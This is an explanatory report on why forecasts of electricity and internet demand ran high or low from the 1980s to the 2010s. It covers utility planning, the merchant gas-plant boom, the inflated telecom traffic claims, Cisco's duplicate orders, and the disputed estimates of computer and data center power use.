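In a prudence review, the commission asks whether a utility's decision was reasonable given what its managers knew at the time. If it was not, the commission keeps some or all of the cost out of the rate base, and shareholders lose that money. For the $1 billion plant, shareholders gain $175 million if the commission accepts the cost and lose $1 billion if it refuses all of it, so on average they lose money once the chance of full refusal exceeds about 15%. An honest but mistaken forecast can pass this test, so some commissions also ask whether the plant is "used and useful", which can leave shareholders paying for an unforeseen surplus.

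The refusals that Hudson described may explain why NERC's forecasts ran low after 1983. If so, financial incentives had influenced the forecasts, since a planner who weighed only customers' costs would have had no reason to change them. But utilities had also seen a decade of slow growth, which would have led honest forecasters to lower their numbers too. Utilities also face weaker checks. Regulators can audit projects, and the delay between spending money and winning higher prices encourages a utility to economize in the meantime.

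Early requirements for advance planning were modest. Florida law has required utilities to file ten-year site plans since January 1974. During the 1970s analysts also developed least-cost planning, which required utilities to consider conservation alongside new plants. It grew into integrated resource planning over the late 1980s and 1990s. The new plans addressed the Averch–Johnson problem indirectly. Utilities still earned a return on plants and usually not on conservation, but they now had to show regulators and the public why a plant was the better choice.

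The Florida Public Service Commission (2015) describes how utilities plan new supply in a review it considered at an *Internal Affairs* meeting. A utility updates its load forecast, works out when existing supply will no longer be enough, screens possible plants and ways to reduce demand, and looks for the cheapest combination. Because the forecast sets the date and size of the need, an error in it carries into every later step. The commission classifies each plan as "suitable" or "unsuitable" in an annual review that does not bind the utility, but it can raise its concerns again when the utility asks for permission to build.

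Planning rules generally require openness but not tests of accuracy. According to Carvallo and colleagues, states do not usually require utilities to validate their forecasting models, although California does. None of the older plans in their study contained enough information for an outsider to reproduce the forecast.

Determined reviewers can still change a forecast. In 2022 Florida Power & Light proposed planning for an extreme winter peak, then withdrew the proposal that July after objections from the commission's staff, the state's public counsel and environmental groups. One objector, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, reported the withdrawal and argued that the plan would have led to overbuilding. The objections succeeded because the company had stated its change in method explicitly. Reviewers would have found it harder to object to an optimistic economic assumption.

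### Twelve western utilities, 2003–2014

Carvallo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory provide the most detailed record of how these plans performed. They compared plans that utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with outcomes through 2014, a span of seven to eleven years. Their sample was the twelve largest utilities in the western grid, excluding three Californian companies that plan under different rules. The twelve serve about a third of the region's customers. The researchers subtracted expected savings from conservation programs to make the forecasts comparable with actual sales, and treated the 2008 recession as a "stress test" of the planning process.

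Every utility except NorthWestern Energy overestimated growth in energy use. The forecasts ranged from 0.6% to 2.6% a year, while actual growth averaged close to zero. Eight of the eleven utilities that forecast peak demand overestimated its growth. The later plans were not much more accurate.

| Utility | First year of forecast | Forecast energy growth to 2014 (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
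|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 2006 | 2.35 | −0.07 |
| Avista | 2009 | 1.78 | −0.41 |
| Avista | 2011 | 1.62 | −1.11 |
| Idaho Power | 2006 | 1.79 | −0.06 |
| Idaho Power | 2010 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Idaho Power | 2012 | 2.12 | −0.35 |
| Portland General Electric | 2007 | 1.78 | 0.23 |
| Portland General Electric | 2012 | 2.30 | −0.18 |
| Seattle City Light | 2006 | 1.52 | −0.19 |
| Seattle City Light | 2012 | 1.93 | −0.84 |

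Avista lowered its forecasts, but actual growth fell faster. Idaho Power and Portland General raised theirs. The last periods cover only two or three years, so one mild winter or factory closure could explain much of an error. But nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

The utilities blamed the slow recovery from the recession. In its 2009 plan, Avista expected the recession to end by 2011, and it still expected this in its 2011 plan. It did not report until 2015 that jobs and population in its area had begun to recover. Many professional economists had also expected a quicker rebound. Some utilities also cited conservation programs that had saved more than expected, but Carvallo and colleagues judged this clearly secondary.

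The years before the recession support this account. Early forecasts by PacifiCorp, Public Service Company of Colorado and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power seem to have been too low until the crisis. If these utilities had been padding their forecasts to win approval for plants, the forecasts would more likely have been too high in good years as well.

Reliance on the same suppliers then spread the error. By the later plans, most of the twelve utilities bought economic forecasts from one firm, IHS Global Insight. A utility planner, speaking anonymously, told Carvallo and colleagues that one supplier's county forecasts had consistently overstated the recovery. The planner added that state governments used the same supplier to forecast tax revenue, and that commission staff often seemed to trust outside forecasts more than a utility's own. A utility could therefore protect itself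 from criticism by using outside forecasts. This gave utilities an incentive to agree with other forecasters, which leads to high forecasts only when the others are also high.

The utilities' own estimates of uncertainty also don't fit the unequal-cost argument well. Public Service Company of Colorado forecast annual energy growth of 1.6% in its low case and 2.0% in its high case, but actual growth was −0.4%. A planner who believed demand was that predictable would have needed very little extra capacity as a precaution. Only NorthWestern and Sierra Pacific Power published ranges wide enough to include actual energy growth.

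Fear of shortage may better explain what the utilities bought. The twelve had forecast that their combined peak demand would grow by about 9 GW by 2014. They planned about 12 GW of new capacity, counting only what would be available at the peak, and acquired about 11 GW. Between 2007 and 2014 they added more than 8 GW while their combined peak rose by less than 1 GW. Replacing retired plants accounts for about a third of the excess. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that utilities may have been hedging against a sudden rebound, and peaks did recover quickly at some utilities. They did not examine other possible causes, such as state requirements to buy renewable power.

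Many utilities had tested in their plans what would happen if load grew more slowly, and some had found that they should then delay or shrink their purchases by 20–40%. When load did grow more slowly, most purchases still followed the original plan. Few utilities had stated in their plans what they would do if a low case occurred. Utah was an exception because its commission required PacifiCorp to state in advance how it would respond to particular outcomes.

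A follow-up, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Exploring the relationship between planning and procurement in Western U.S. electric utilities*, compared plans and purchases at the same twelve utilities and looked closely at three. It found that utilities used little of the information in their long-term plans when they bought capacity, relying instead on the newest information available. Inflated forecasts may therefore have contributed less to the surplus than critics and regulators assumed. However, the newest information may itself have been another forecast that the economy would soon recover.

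### Direct evidence of strategic forecasting

The evidence that utilities forecast high on purpose is thin. RMI found that planners had overestimated demand by about one percentage point for each year of the forecast, or more than 10% after ten years. It listed shareholder profit and the greater cost of shortages as causes, but did not separate their effects. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance examined seven of the ten largest US utilities and found that their forecasts were 17% too high on average over three years. It inferred a profit motive, but its oldest forecasts date from 2006 to 2008, just before or during the recession, and it did not compare these utilities with publicly owned ones.

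Berkeley Lab's figures for twelve utilities allow a rough comparison by owner. The ten investor-owned utilities overestimated annual energy growth by an average of 1.8 percentage points, while the two city-owned utilities, in Los Angeles and Seattle, overestimated it by 0.75 points. For peak demand growth, the nine investor-owned utilities with forecasts were too high by an average of 1.1 points, and the two cities were too low by 0.5. Utilities also built about four fifths of the new capacity themselves and bought the rest under contracts. The profit motive would produce this pattern, but two cities are too few to show that it did. Location and customer mix may also explain some of the difference, because both cities are on the prosperous West Coast and utilities with more industrial customers tended to have larger errors regardless of region. Seattle's utility, which has no shareholders,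 also kept overestimating after the recession.

Florida would offer a better comparison. Four investor-owned utilities, six municipal utilities and one rural cooperative filed ten-year plans there in 2015. They had been through the same recession and filed under the same rules, and the commission already measures the accuracy of their sales forecasts. If the investor-owned utilities' forecasts had been consistently higher than the others' after allowing for differences in their customers, profit would be the most likely reason.

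## Shortage fears and the overbuilding of gas plants and fiber networks, 1990–2004

Merchant generators led a building boom that raised US gas-fired capacity by a net 250 GW between 1999 and 2006, well ahead of the growth in demand. These companies have no rate base and sell power at market prices, so their investors lose money if a plant is not needed, whereas a utility can often pass the cost of overbuilding to its customers. The surplus therefore cannot be explained by the incentive to enlarge a rate base, or by a habit of forecasting high, since official forecasts in the 1990s had been too low.

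### NERC's low forecasts

NERC's forecasts of US summer peak demand had been too low since 1983. Some consultants relied on NERC's figures when advising clients on power markets, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly, because the figures were compiled from utilities' own information, which consultants usually couldn't get.

In 2000 NERC conceded that it had substantially underestimated demand and said it would revise its methods, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* (2000). It still expected peak demand and energy use to grow only 1.9% a year over the next decade. Its new forecast for each of the country's three separate grids was below that grid's growth over the previous ten years.

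| Grid | Growth over the previous ten years (% a year) | NERC's forecast in 2000 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Western | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In the East, demand would rise 34% in ten years at 3% annual growth and 18% at 1.7%. NERC attributed the fast growth of the 1990s to a strong economy and extreme weather at peak times. Weather can explain only part of the 1.3-point difference between the two rates. A heat wave that raised the final summer's peak by 5% would have added about half a percentage point a year to ten-year growth. Some merchant companies rejected NERC's forecast and expected demand to grow 3% a year or more for the next three to five years.

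### California's shortage and the federal response

California's legislature voted unanimously in 1996 to open the state's electricity industry to competition, and the new wholesale markets started in March 1998. Andrew Ford of Washington State University reports in *Simulating the Patterns of Power Plant Construction in California* (2001) that no new plant opened in time for the summers of 1998, 1999 or 2000, while demand grew every year. In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices rose to four or five times the previous year's level.

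Electric bills in San Diego roughly tripled. The state had frozen the retail prices of its two largest utilities, Southern California Edison and Pacific Gas and Electric, so they had to buy expensive power and resell it at a loss. Together they had lost about $6 billion by the end of the summer and $12 billion by the end of the year. On January 17, 2001, California had its first rolling blackout.

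The state and federal agencies that investigated the crisis agreed that the lack of new capacity was a major cause. Other factors contributed too, as the price of natural gas had doubled, pollution permits had become expensive, and some generating companies withheld plants or bid far above their costs.

State forecasters had projected the growth in demand, but legislators hardly discussed whether supply would keep up, according to a San Jose Mercury News article that Ford quotes. The California Energy Commission's staff made a related mistake in their 1997 forecast of market prices. They assumed that after 2002 the price would equal the cost of a new plant, because any higher price would attract builders who would bring it back down. This implies that new plants appear as soon as they are profitable, but plants take years to permit and build.

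In May 2001 the National Energy Policy Development Group (2001), a White House panel led by Vice President Dick Cheney, wrote that the country faced its worst energy shortage since the oil embargoes of the 1970s. It expected electricity demand to rise 45% over 20 years and concluded that the country would need 1,300 to 1,900 new power plants. *White House plan promotes more nuclear power* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reported that this meant 60 to 90 plants a year. The trade magazine EC&M put the total at 393,000 MW of new capacity by 2020.

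The forecast of a 45% rise over 20 years was not extreme by the standards of the 1990s. It works out to 1.9% a year, the same rate that NERC expected. Actual use rose by less than 10% over that period. Before the plan came out, the environmental group NRDC (2001) had objected that energy efficiency and renewable power could replace 60% of the new plants that Cheney wanted. It cited the Energy Department's own study, published in November 2000. Other commentators argued instead that the internet would need huge amounts of new power.

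The panel was also calling for plants that developers had already planned. NERC had reported in 2000 that companies had announced more than 190,000 MW of new capacity by 2004, almost half of what the panel wanted by 2020. NERC expected demand to rise by 60,500 MW over the same period. If the merchant companies had been right that demand would grow 3% a year, it would have risen by about 97,000 MW, only half of what they had announced, so the argument over the growth rate mattered less than the number of plants.

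Several analysts recognized the overbuilding of gas plants at the time. In September 2000, the consultants Seiple and Leitner (2000) warned in *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment* that some regions could have a glut as early as 2001, just after developers and their lenders had invested more than $30 billion. A review that Ford co-wrote for EPRI that year projected 212 GW of new gas-fired plants within five years, two to three times what demand growth required.

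### How construction delays cause overbuilding

Suppose demand rises by 10 units and then stays level, and a new plant takes three years to build. Each year builders order enough plants to fill the current shortage, without counting those already under construction.

| Year | Supply compared with demand | Already under construction | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 short | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 short | 10 | 10 |
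| 3 | 10 short | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | balanced | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 surplus | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 surplus | 0 | 0 |

The builders order 30 units to fill a shortage of 10, although all of them know exactly what demand is. In this example, total orders equal the shortage multiplied by the number of years a plant takes to build, so if a plant took only one year, they would order the right amount. If demand later grew by 2 units a year, it would take ten years to use up the surplus of 20.

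A monopoly utility is unlikely to make this mistake because it knows what it has ordered, whereas competing companies have to find out what their rivals are building and decide how much of what they hear to believe.

John Sterman of MIT measured how well people do this kind of counting in an experiment described in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987). Teams of four played a board game in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders for beer up a chain and ship the beer back down. Each player saw only the orders from the next player down the chain and received beer several weeks after ordering it. Holding a case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and failing to supply one cost $1.00. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

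That increase of four cases led factories to raise their orders from 4 to an average peak of 32, seven times the increase in what customers bought. Stocks ran out, then piled up. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information. Sterman estimated from the players' orders that they took into account only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this mistake to that of a diner who is still hungry and orders another dinner every time the waiter walks by. Most players blamed the swings on outside events, although customer demand had changed only once.

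If builders in the example above subtract the same 34% of what is under construction from the shortage, they order 10 units in the first year, 6.6 in the second and 4.4 in the third. The total is 21 units, still twice what they need. The experiment has limits as evidence about power companies. Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games after discarding those with bookkeeping errors, and the players were students and executives, not plant developers. The players also could not talk to one another, whereas developers could read state lists of proposed plants.

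Ford had simulated plant developers directly in a model he built for the California Energy Commission in the summer of 2000. In the model, peak demand starts at 46 GW and grows 2% a year, and investors can predict it. A new gas plant needs an average price of about $31 per megawatt-hour to cover its cost. Getting a permit takes a year and construction another. Investors build if they estimate that the price will be high enough when their plant opens.

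In the base case, every investor is what Ford calls a "believer", who ignores a rival's plant until seeing it run. For two years prices are too low for anyone to build. Summer prices climb from $32 to $47 by the third summer, and investors then build 6.6 GW in a single wave, although demand grows by only about 1 GW a year. The average price falls to between $24 and $26, well below the cost of a new plant, and nobody builds again for the rest of the eight-year simulation.

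When Ford made every simulated investor count rivals' plants from the day construction began, about 1 GW opened each year and there was no glut. But summer prices stayed near $45 year after year because investors built only as fast as high prices justified, and Ford doubted that customers would tolerate this for long. When only half of the investors counted rivals' plants, a boom of about 5 GW returned because the other half kept building after those investors had stopped. The largest boom, 7.5 GW, came when three quarters of the investors were believers and the rest copied what others were building.

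Ford assumed these kinds of behavior rather than measuring them, and wrote that the model was meant for general understanding, not year-by-year forecasting. Commercial real estate offers some support for the assumption, since developers there can also see their rivals' buildings and have often overbuilt anyway. Power plant developers also had a sensible reason to discount announced plants, because opponents could delay or stop them, particularly in California. NERC calculated that even if developers built only half of the announced capacity, spare capacity would reach 15% to 27% in parts of the country.

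### The collapse of the merchant generators

By January 2001 California had six large gas plants under construction, totaling 4,308 MW, and companies had announced or applied for several times that capacity. Similar plants were being built elsewhere, and as they opened, merchant companies ran into trouble. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Lenders became reluctant to refinance other merchant companies, and investment in new plants fell sharply. The glut of capacity was only one cause of the decline, along with accounting scandals, the end of the stock market boom and uncertainty about market rules.

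Ford had expected large developers such as Calpine to cover losses in California with profits from regions where power was still scarce. That strategy offered little protection because so many regions were overbuilding at once. Calpine filed for bankruptcy in December 2005.

The surplus took years to shrink. In 2004, for the first time since 1999, demand grew by more than the capacity developers added, according to an industry discussion in Project Finance's *A new dawn?*. One participant estimated that the Southeast probably had 20% to 25% more capacity than published reserve margins showed, because those figures left out unfinished and mothballed plants. The price of natural gas had also risen faster than the price of electricity, so gas turbines were running for fewer hours, a problem that even an accurate demand forecast would not have prevented.

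Many of the economists in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The Economists* (2002) feared that developers would now build too little and that some regions would be short of power again within a couple of years. In the Southeast, idle plants could have delayed such a shortage.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Telecommunications companies overbuilt in the same years, but they relied on an incorrect demand figure. Executives, investors and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 13-fold in a year.

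Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic on the backbone, the main US internet links, was growing by about 100% a year. Odlyzko explains in *Internet growth* that traffic did double about every 100 days for a short period in 1995 and 1996, but growth then returned to about one doubling a year. The backbone carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, 13 to 23 times as much. If traffic had doubled every 100 days over those four years, it would have grown about 25,000-fold.

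Odlyzko also showed that anyone could have tested the claim with simple arithmetic. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown 17 million-fold, enough to send 1.5 million bits per second to each of 500 million users around the clock. Most of those users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

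The claim still reached a US Commerce Department white paper, which stated in April 1998 that UUNET, a large backbone company, "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days". Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the statement through the white paper's footnote to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a second message three days later, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another UUNET executive, had mostly been talking about growth in capacity, not traffic, and only on UUNET's own network. The white paper had presented this as growth in traffic across the whole internet.

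Few people could check the claimed growth rate of internet traffic. The National Science Foundation had funded the backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well, but private companies then took over, and most kept their figures to themselves. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, noted that the true growth rate took five years to emerge. Coffman and Odlyzko had published an estimate in October 1998, but it relied partly on indirect evidence and did little to displace the better-known number.

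In late 2000 James Crowe, who ran the fiber company Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He presented this as proof that the country's fiber could not possibly meet demand within a few years, a shortage that would have been very profitable for Level 3. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, had no network to sell but wrote that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999.

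A company planning its network two years ahead would need four times its current capacity if traffic doubled every year, and almost 160 times if it doubled every 100 days. No company could build fast enough to meet the second rate, so almost any amount of cable looked safe to companies that believed in it.

Capacity grew faster than traffic, and much of it stood idle. Odlyzko reports that on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. The share of the link's capacity in use therefore fell by roughly four-fifths. Some of the idle capacity was useful, because users want quick responses and lightly used links provide them. Odlyzko expected users to keep paying for spare capacity as prices fell, so it is hard to say how much of the unused cable resulted from bad forecasts.

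### Duplicate orders

The companies that supplied equipment to these networks also had order books that overstated what customers wanted. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives four reasons why orders swing more widely at each step from the shop back to the factory. Companies forecast from their customers' orders instead of final sales, place orders in batches, stock up when prices are low, and exaggerate what they need when supplies are short.

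Suppose a manufacturer can fill only half of its orders, so it ships each customer half of what they asked for. A customer that needs 100 units can get them by ordering 200. If every customer does this, orders will be double what customers need. Customers may also place the same order with several suppliers, buy from the first that delivers, and cancel the rest, as computer makers did in the 1980s when they feared a shortage of memory chips. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and when it stopped rationing, many resellers cancelled. The company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unneeded capacity.

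Lee and colleagues regard this behavior as rational, in contrast to Sterman's account, in which people misjudge a system they don't understand. If the buyers are rational, training them will not help, and the supplier has to change the conditions they face, for example by obtaining data on final sales. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required this data in their contracts with resellers.

Evidence supports both explanations. In Sterman's game each supplier had only one customer, so nobody could gain by ordering more than a rival, but orders still swung widely. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, a study of one supplier and 73 stores, measured the effect of shortages on real orders for 3,251 products over 1,370 days. Stores rushed to build up stock when they expected a shortage, which raised the measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%, a modest part of the swings.

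Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, is the best-known case from the telecom boom. Tired of long waits, customers in 2000 ordered the same goods from several distributors, according to the trade magazine Material Handling & Logistics. Cisco stockpiled components and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Then customers cancelled the duplicate orders, new orders failed to arrive, and the backlog disappeared. Cisco (2001) announced in April that it expected quarterly revenue to fall about 30% from the previous quarter's $6.7 billion and that it would cut about 8,500 workers.

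Cisco reported a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory in its annual report. It said it had stocked up on parts with long lead times because they were scarce, and that demand had then fallen suddenly. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that John Chambers, the chief executive, described the drop as worse than a 100-year flood, although danger signs had been accumulating for almost a year as internet start-ups failed.

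Duplicate orders and a real fall in demand both contributed to Cisco's write-off, and their effects are hard to separate. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, which starts from the write-off, models a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. If both are out of stock, a customer orders from both and cancels one order when the other arrives. A manufacturer that does not allow for this misjudges how many customers it has and how much they mind waiting, and can then build the wrong amount of capacity. But Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase also wrote down large amounts of unsold stock in the first half of 2001, according to the magazine CFO, and an industry-wide slump would have hurt all of them even without duplicate orders.

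Cisco's customers could cancel duplicate orders with little or no penalty, just as data center developers could later cancel many of their requests for grid connections. But Cisco had bought its parts in advance and could not return most of them. By July 2001 it had used only $49 million of the inventory it had written down in its products and sold another $89 million.

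## Predictions that computers would overwhelm the grid, 1998–2020

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills that repeated the claim that web traffic was doubling every three months. They estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and the factories that made them used about 13%. They expected computers and the internet to use half of the grid's output within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the emails that followed.

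### The calculation and its correction

Mills had worked out the 8% in a longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*. He divided the equipment into eight categories and multiplied the number of devices in each by the power that one device used and the hours it ran. For the large computers behind major websites, he assumed 33,000 machines drawing 250 kilowatts (kW) each, all year round:

33,000 × 250 kW × 8,760 hours = 72 billion kilowatt-hours, or 72 terawatt-hours (TWh)

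The eight categories added up to 295 TWh. This was an end-use estimate, which is only as good as the figure for each device.

Jonathan Koomey led energy forecasting at Berkeley Lab. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (December 1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues went through Mills's eight categories and replaced the assumptions they could check. Their total was 36 TWh, about an eighth of Mills's.

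| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills counted websites, but one server hosts several |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Estimated from electricity used per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, and fewer hours online |
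| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 300 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 50 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | A fifth as much electricity per PC |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The Berkeley team estimated that a large computer used 19.2 kW, including attached equipment and cooling. It started with IBM's newest model, which was rated at up to 6.4 kW, and halved that figure because electronic equipment typically uses a third to a half of its rated power. It then multiplied by four to allow for disk drives and other attached machines, and added 50% for cooling. Mills's figure of 250 kW would have suited a supercomputer with about 520 processors.

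Brian Hayes examined the figure of 1,000 watts per PC in *The Computer and the Dynamo* (American Scientist, 2001). Mills had cited an online calculator from a maker of backup power supplies, but it gave only 205 watts for the setup he described. Mills attributed the rest to unidentified equipment elsewhere on the network. The Forbes article claimed that every device on a desk needed two or three more out of sight, which would mean 200 to 300 million hidden devices, but Huber and Mills elsewhere counted only 7 million routers and web servers.

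The Berkeley figures were also rough. The team had no data on how many large computers served websites, so they kept Mills's number, and they assumed each web server hosted five sites. They doubted that anyone could say how much of a home PC's electricity use to attribute to the internet, since people also used their PCs to write letters and do their accounts.

In June 2000 they therefore published a count of all office and network equipment, whatever its purpose. This equipment used 74 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity. Adding the manufacture of computers and a share of telephone equipment brought the total to 3.2%, compared with Mills's 13%. A separate study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little reached similar results.

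Hayes also tested the numbers at home. The power ratings on his computer equipment added up to 2,400 watts, almost three times the average load of his whole house. He borrowed a power meter and found that the equipment usually drew 150 to 170 watts while he worked. It still accounted for 9% of his household's electricity, far more than he had expected.

### Mills's defense

Mills defended his estimate before a House subcommittee in February 2000. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, reproduced the testimony and answered it paragraph by paragraph.

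Mills argued that a PC's annual energy use mattered, rather than its peak power. He had assumed 750 kilowatt-hours, and Berkeley Lab's own 1995 study gave 650 for a PC and printer. Koomey replied that the 650 covered all uses of an office PC and included a whole laser printer, which 10 to 20 people would normally share. The figure fell to about 140 if the printer was shared and only the third of office hours that Mills had assigned to the internet was counted.

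Mills had a better case when he complained that the Berkeley team would not give its own estimate of the internet's share. He asked whether he could quote them as believing it was 1%, and they refused. Koomey explained that the internet might also save electricity elsewhere, for example by reducing the need for offices and warehouses, so its direct use would not settle any policy question. But as Mills pointed out, nobody can calculate a net saving without first knowing the direct use. The June 2000 count answered most of this complaint, because the internet could not use more electricity than all the equipment it covered.

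Total electricity sales provided a check that didn't rely on device counts. Jay Hakes, the head of EIA, told the same hearing that sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 2.1% a year since. If the internet had gone from almost nothing in 1995 to 8% of demand in 1999, it would have added about two percentage points a year, nearly all of the growth during an economic boom. Koomey called the slowdown evidence against Mills but thought proving it would take several more years of data.

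The forecast that computers would use half of all electricity received much less scrutiny than the 8% estimate. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) calculated in *Sorry, Wrong Number* that if total demand grew as EIA expected and computers rose from 13% to 50% of it between 1999 and 2010, all other electricity use would have to fall by about a third, while the number of households rose 12%. Even if total demand grew 3.5% a year, other uses would have to fall by more than 15%. Mills had reasoned that spending on computers was growing quickly and that their electricity use would follow, but he had not argued that other uses would fall.

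### Why the claims kept circulating

Koomey and his co-authors found 14 publications from 2000 to 2002 that repeated the figures with little or no indication that they were disputed. Five were investment bank reports. About twenty other articles mentioned the disagreement, and most left the impression that experts were divided.

As the figures spread, publications credited them to more authoritative sources. EPRI's magazine called the 13% "an estimated" share in its winter 2000 issue. In June, USA Today attributed it to EPRI. In spring 2001, Mechanical Engineering Magazine and ZDNet credited similar figures to EIA, although Hakes had told Congress a year earlier that Mills's estimate was much too high. The journalist Robert Bryce reported in Interactive Week that George W. Bush used the 8% in a campaign speech on energy in September 2000.

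Many people believed the numbers because computers were transforming the economy, and it seemed natural that something so important would use a lot of power. Koomey was still arguing against this inference years later in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*. California's blackouts also gave reporters a reason to look for a new source of demand.

The Berkeley memo correcting the Forbes article appeared six months after it, and the full count took more than a year. In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Koomey describes this delay as a structural problem for the news media, since inventing a striking number takes much less time than checking one, and editors regard the subject as old by the time the check is done. Some reporters tried to be fair by giving a range. The Associated Press wrote that the internet's equipment used 1% to 13% of national demand, but this range combined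 estimates of two different things.

The two sides' interests may also have played a part. Mills's report came from the Greening Earth Society, which coal companies and coal-burning utilities had created. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which promoted efficient office equipment through its Energy Star program, paid for much of Berkeley Lab's work, and Mills suggested that the rebuttal had motives beyond scholarship. Unlike in most forecasting disputes, readers did not have to weigh these motives, because anyone could measure a computer's power use with a meter.

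Some companies took the forecast seriously. Koomey knew of a major generator manufacturer that considered changing its strategy in late 2000, during the boom in gas plants, because it expected faster growth in demand. It became more cautious after seeing the measured data.

### What developers requested and what meters showed

Around 2000, developers also began asking individual utilities for power for data centers, the buildings that house servers for websites and companies. One group told Sacramento's utility that it would need 50 to 60 MW, about as much as all other growth in the area's demand in an average year. A data center in New Jersey requested a third as much power as the city of Newark used. Utilities had no public measurements to compare these requests with, because owners kept their power use secret to avoid revealing empty racks, which would have made their data centers look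 unpopular.

Mitchell-Jackson, Koomey and colleagues published the first measurements of data center power use in *Data center power requirements* (2003), after an owner in Silicon Valley gave them access on condition that they disguise confidential data. The press often quoted about 100 watts per square foot for data centers, which would have meant 12.5 MW for this 125,000-square-foot building. The data center actually used 0.9 MW.

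Much of the difference came from applying the figure to the wrong area. Computer rooms took up only 22% of the building, and the rest included offices, corridors and space still under construction. Within the computer rooms the gap was smaller but still large:

| Power per square foot of computer room | Watts |
|---|---|
| Computers, as designed | 60 |
| Computers, as measured in January 2001 | 16 |
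| Computers plus cooling, lighting and power losses, as measured | 33 |

Electricity bills from four other data centers gave totals below 40 watts per square foot.

Several design practices led engineers to overestimate power use. The rating on a piece of equipment is the most its power supply could draw in the worst conditions, but network equipment typically drew about 30% of its rating. Some servers have two power supplies, each on its own circuit, in case one fails, so adding up the circuits counts the same server twice. Electrical engineers then added a safety margin to a load that the cooling system's designers had already overestimated. Because these factors multiply, a room that is one-third full of equipment drawing half its rating uses a sixth of the power that a designer would calculate from the ratings of a full room.

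At the Silicon Valley site, unused rack capacity mattered most. Customers had rented all the space but filled only about a third of the rack capacity. If they had filled the rest with similar equipment, the computers would have drawn roughly 47 watts per square foot, much closer to the design figure of 60. The developers had therefore planned reasonably for a full building but mainly misjudged how soon customers would fill it. A utility that compared the request only with the first year's meter readings could not have told whether the remaining load would arrive late or never.

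Adding up requests also caused errors, because developers sometimes approached several utilities to find the best rate. Mitchell-Jackson and her colleagues warned that forecasters could count the same data center more than once, just as Cisco had counted duplicate orders for its equipment. Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) put the combined power demand of US data centers that rented space to other companies at less than 500 MW in 2000, about 0.12% of the country's electricity.

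### The 2007 federal projection

Electricity use by data centers doubled from a small base of 28 TWh in 2000 to 56 TWh in 2005, and Congress asked for a study. Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) wrote it for the EPA, and several of them, including Koomey, had worked on the corrections to Mills. Their *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* put use in 2006 at 61 TWh, about 1.5% of the US total. They expected use to almost double in five years, to more than 100 TWh, if recent trends continued, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Issues Its Final Report on Server and Data Center Efficiency*.

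Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, checked the projection at the request of The New York Times. He used new figures from the market research firm IDC for the number of servers in use, and made two estimates. The higher one assumed that electricity use per server had kept growing at its earlier rate, and the lower one assumed that it had not grown. The estimates for 2010 were 67 and 86 TWh, or 1.7% and 2.2% of US electricity. Under the expectations of 2007, the figure would have been 108 TWh.

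Later data supported the bottom of the range. Koomey's *Surprise!* quotes a Berkeley Lab report that estimated 70 TWh for 2014, 4% more than in 2010, which implies about 67 TWh in 2010. On that basis, the 2007 expectation for 2010 was about 60% too high.

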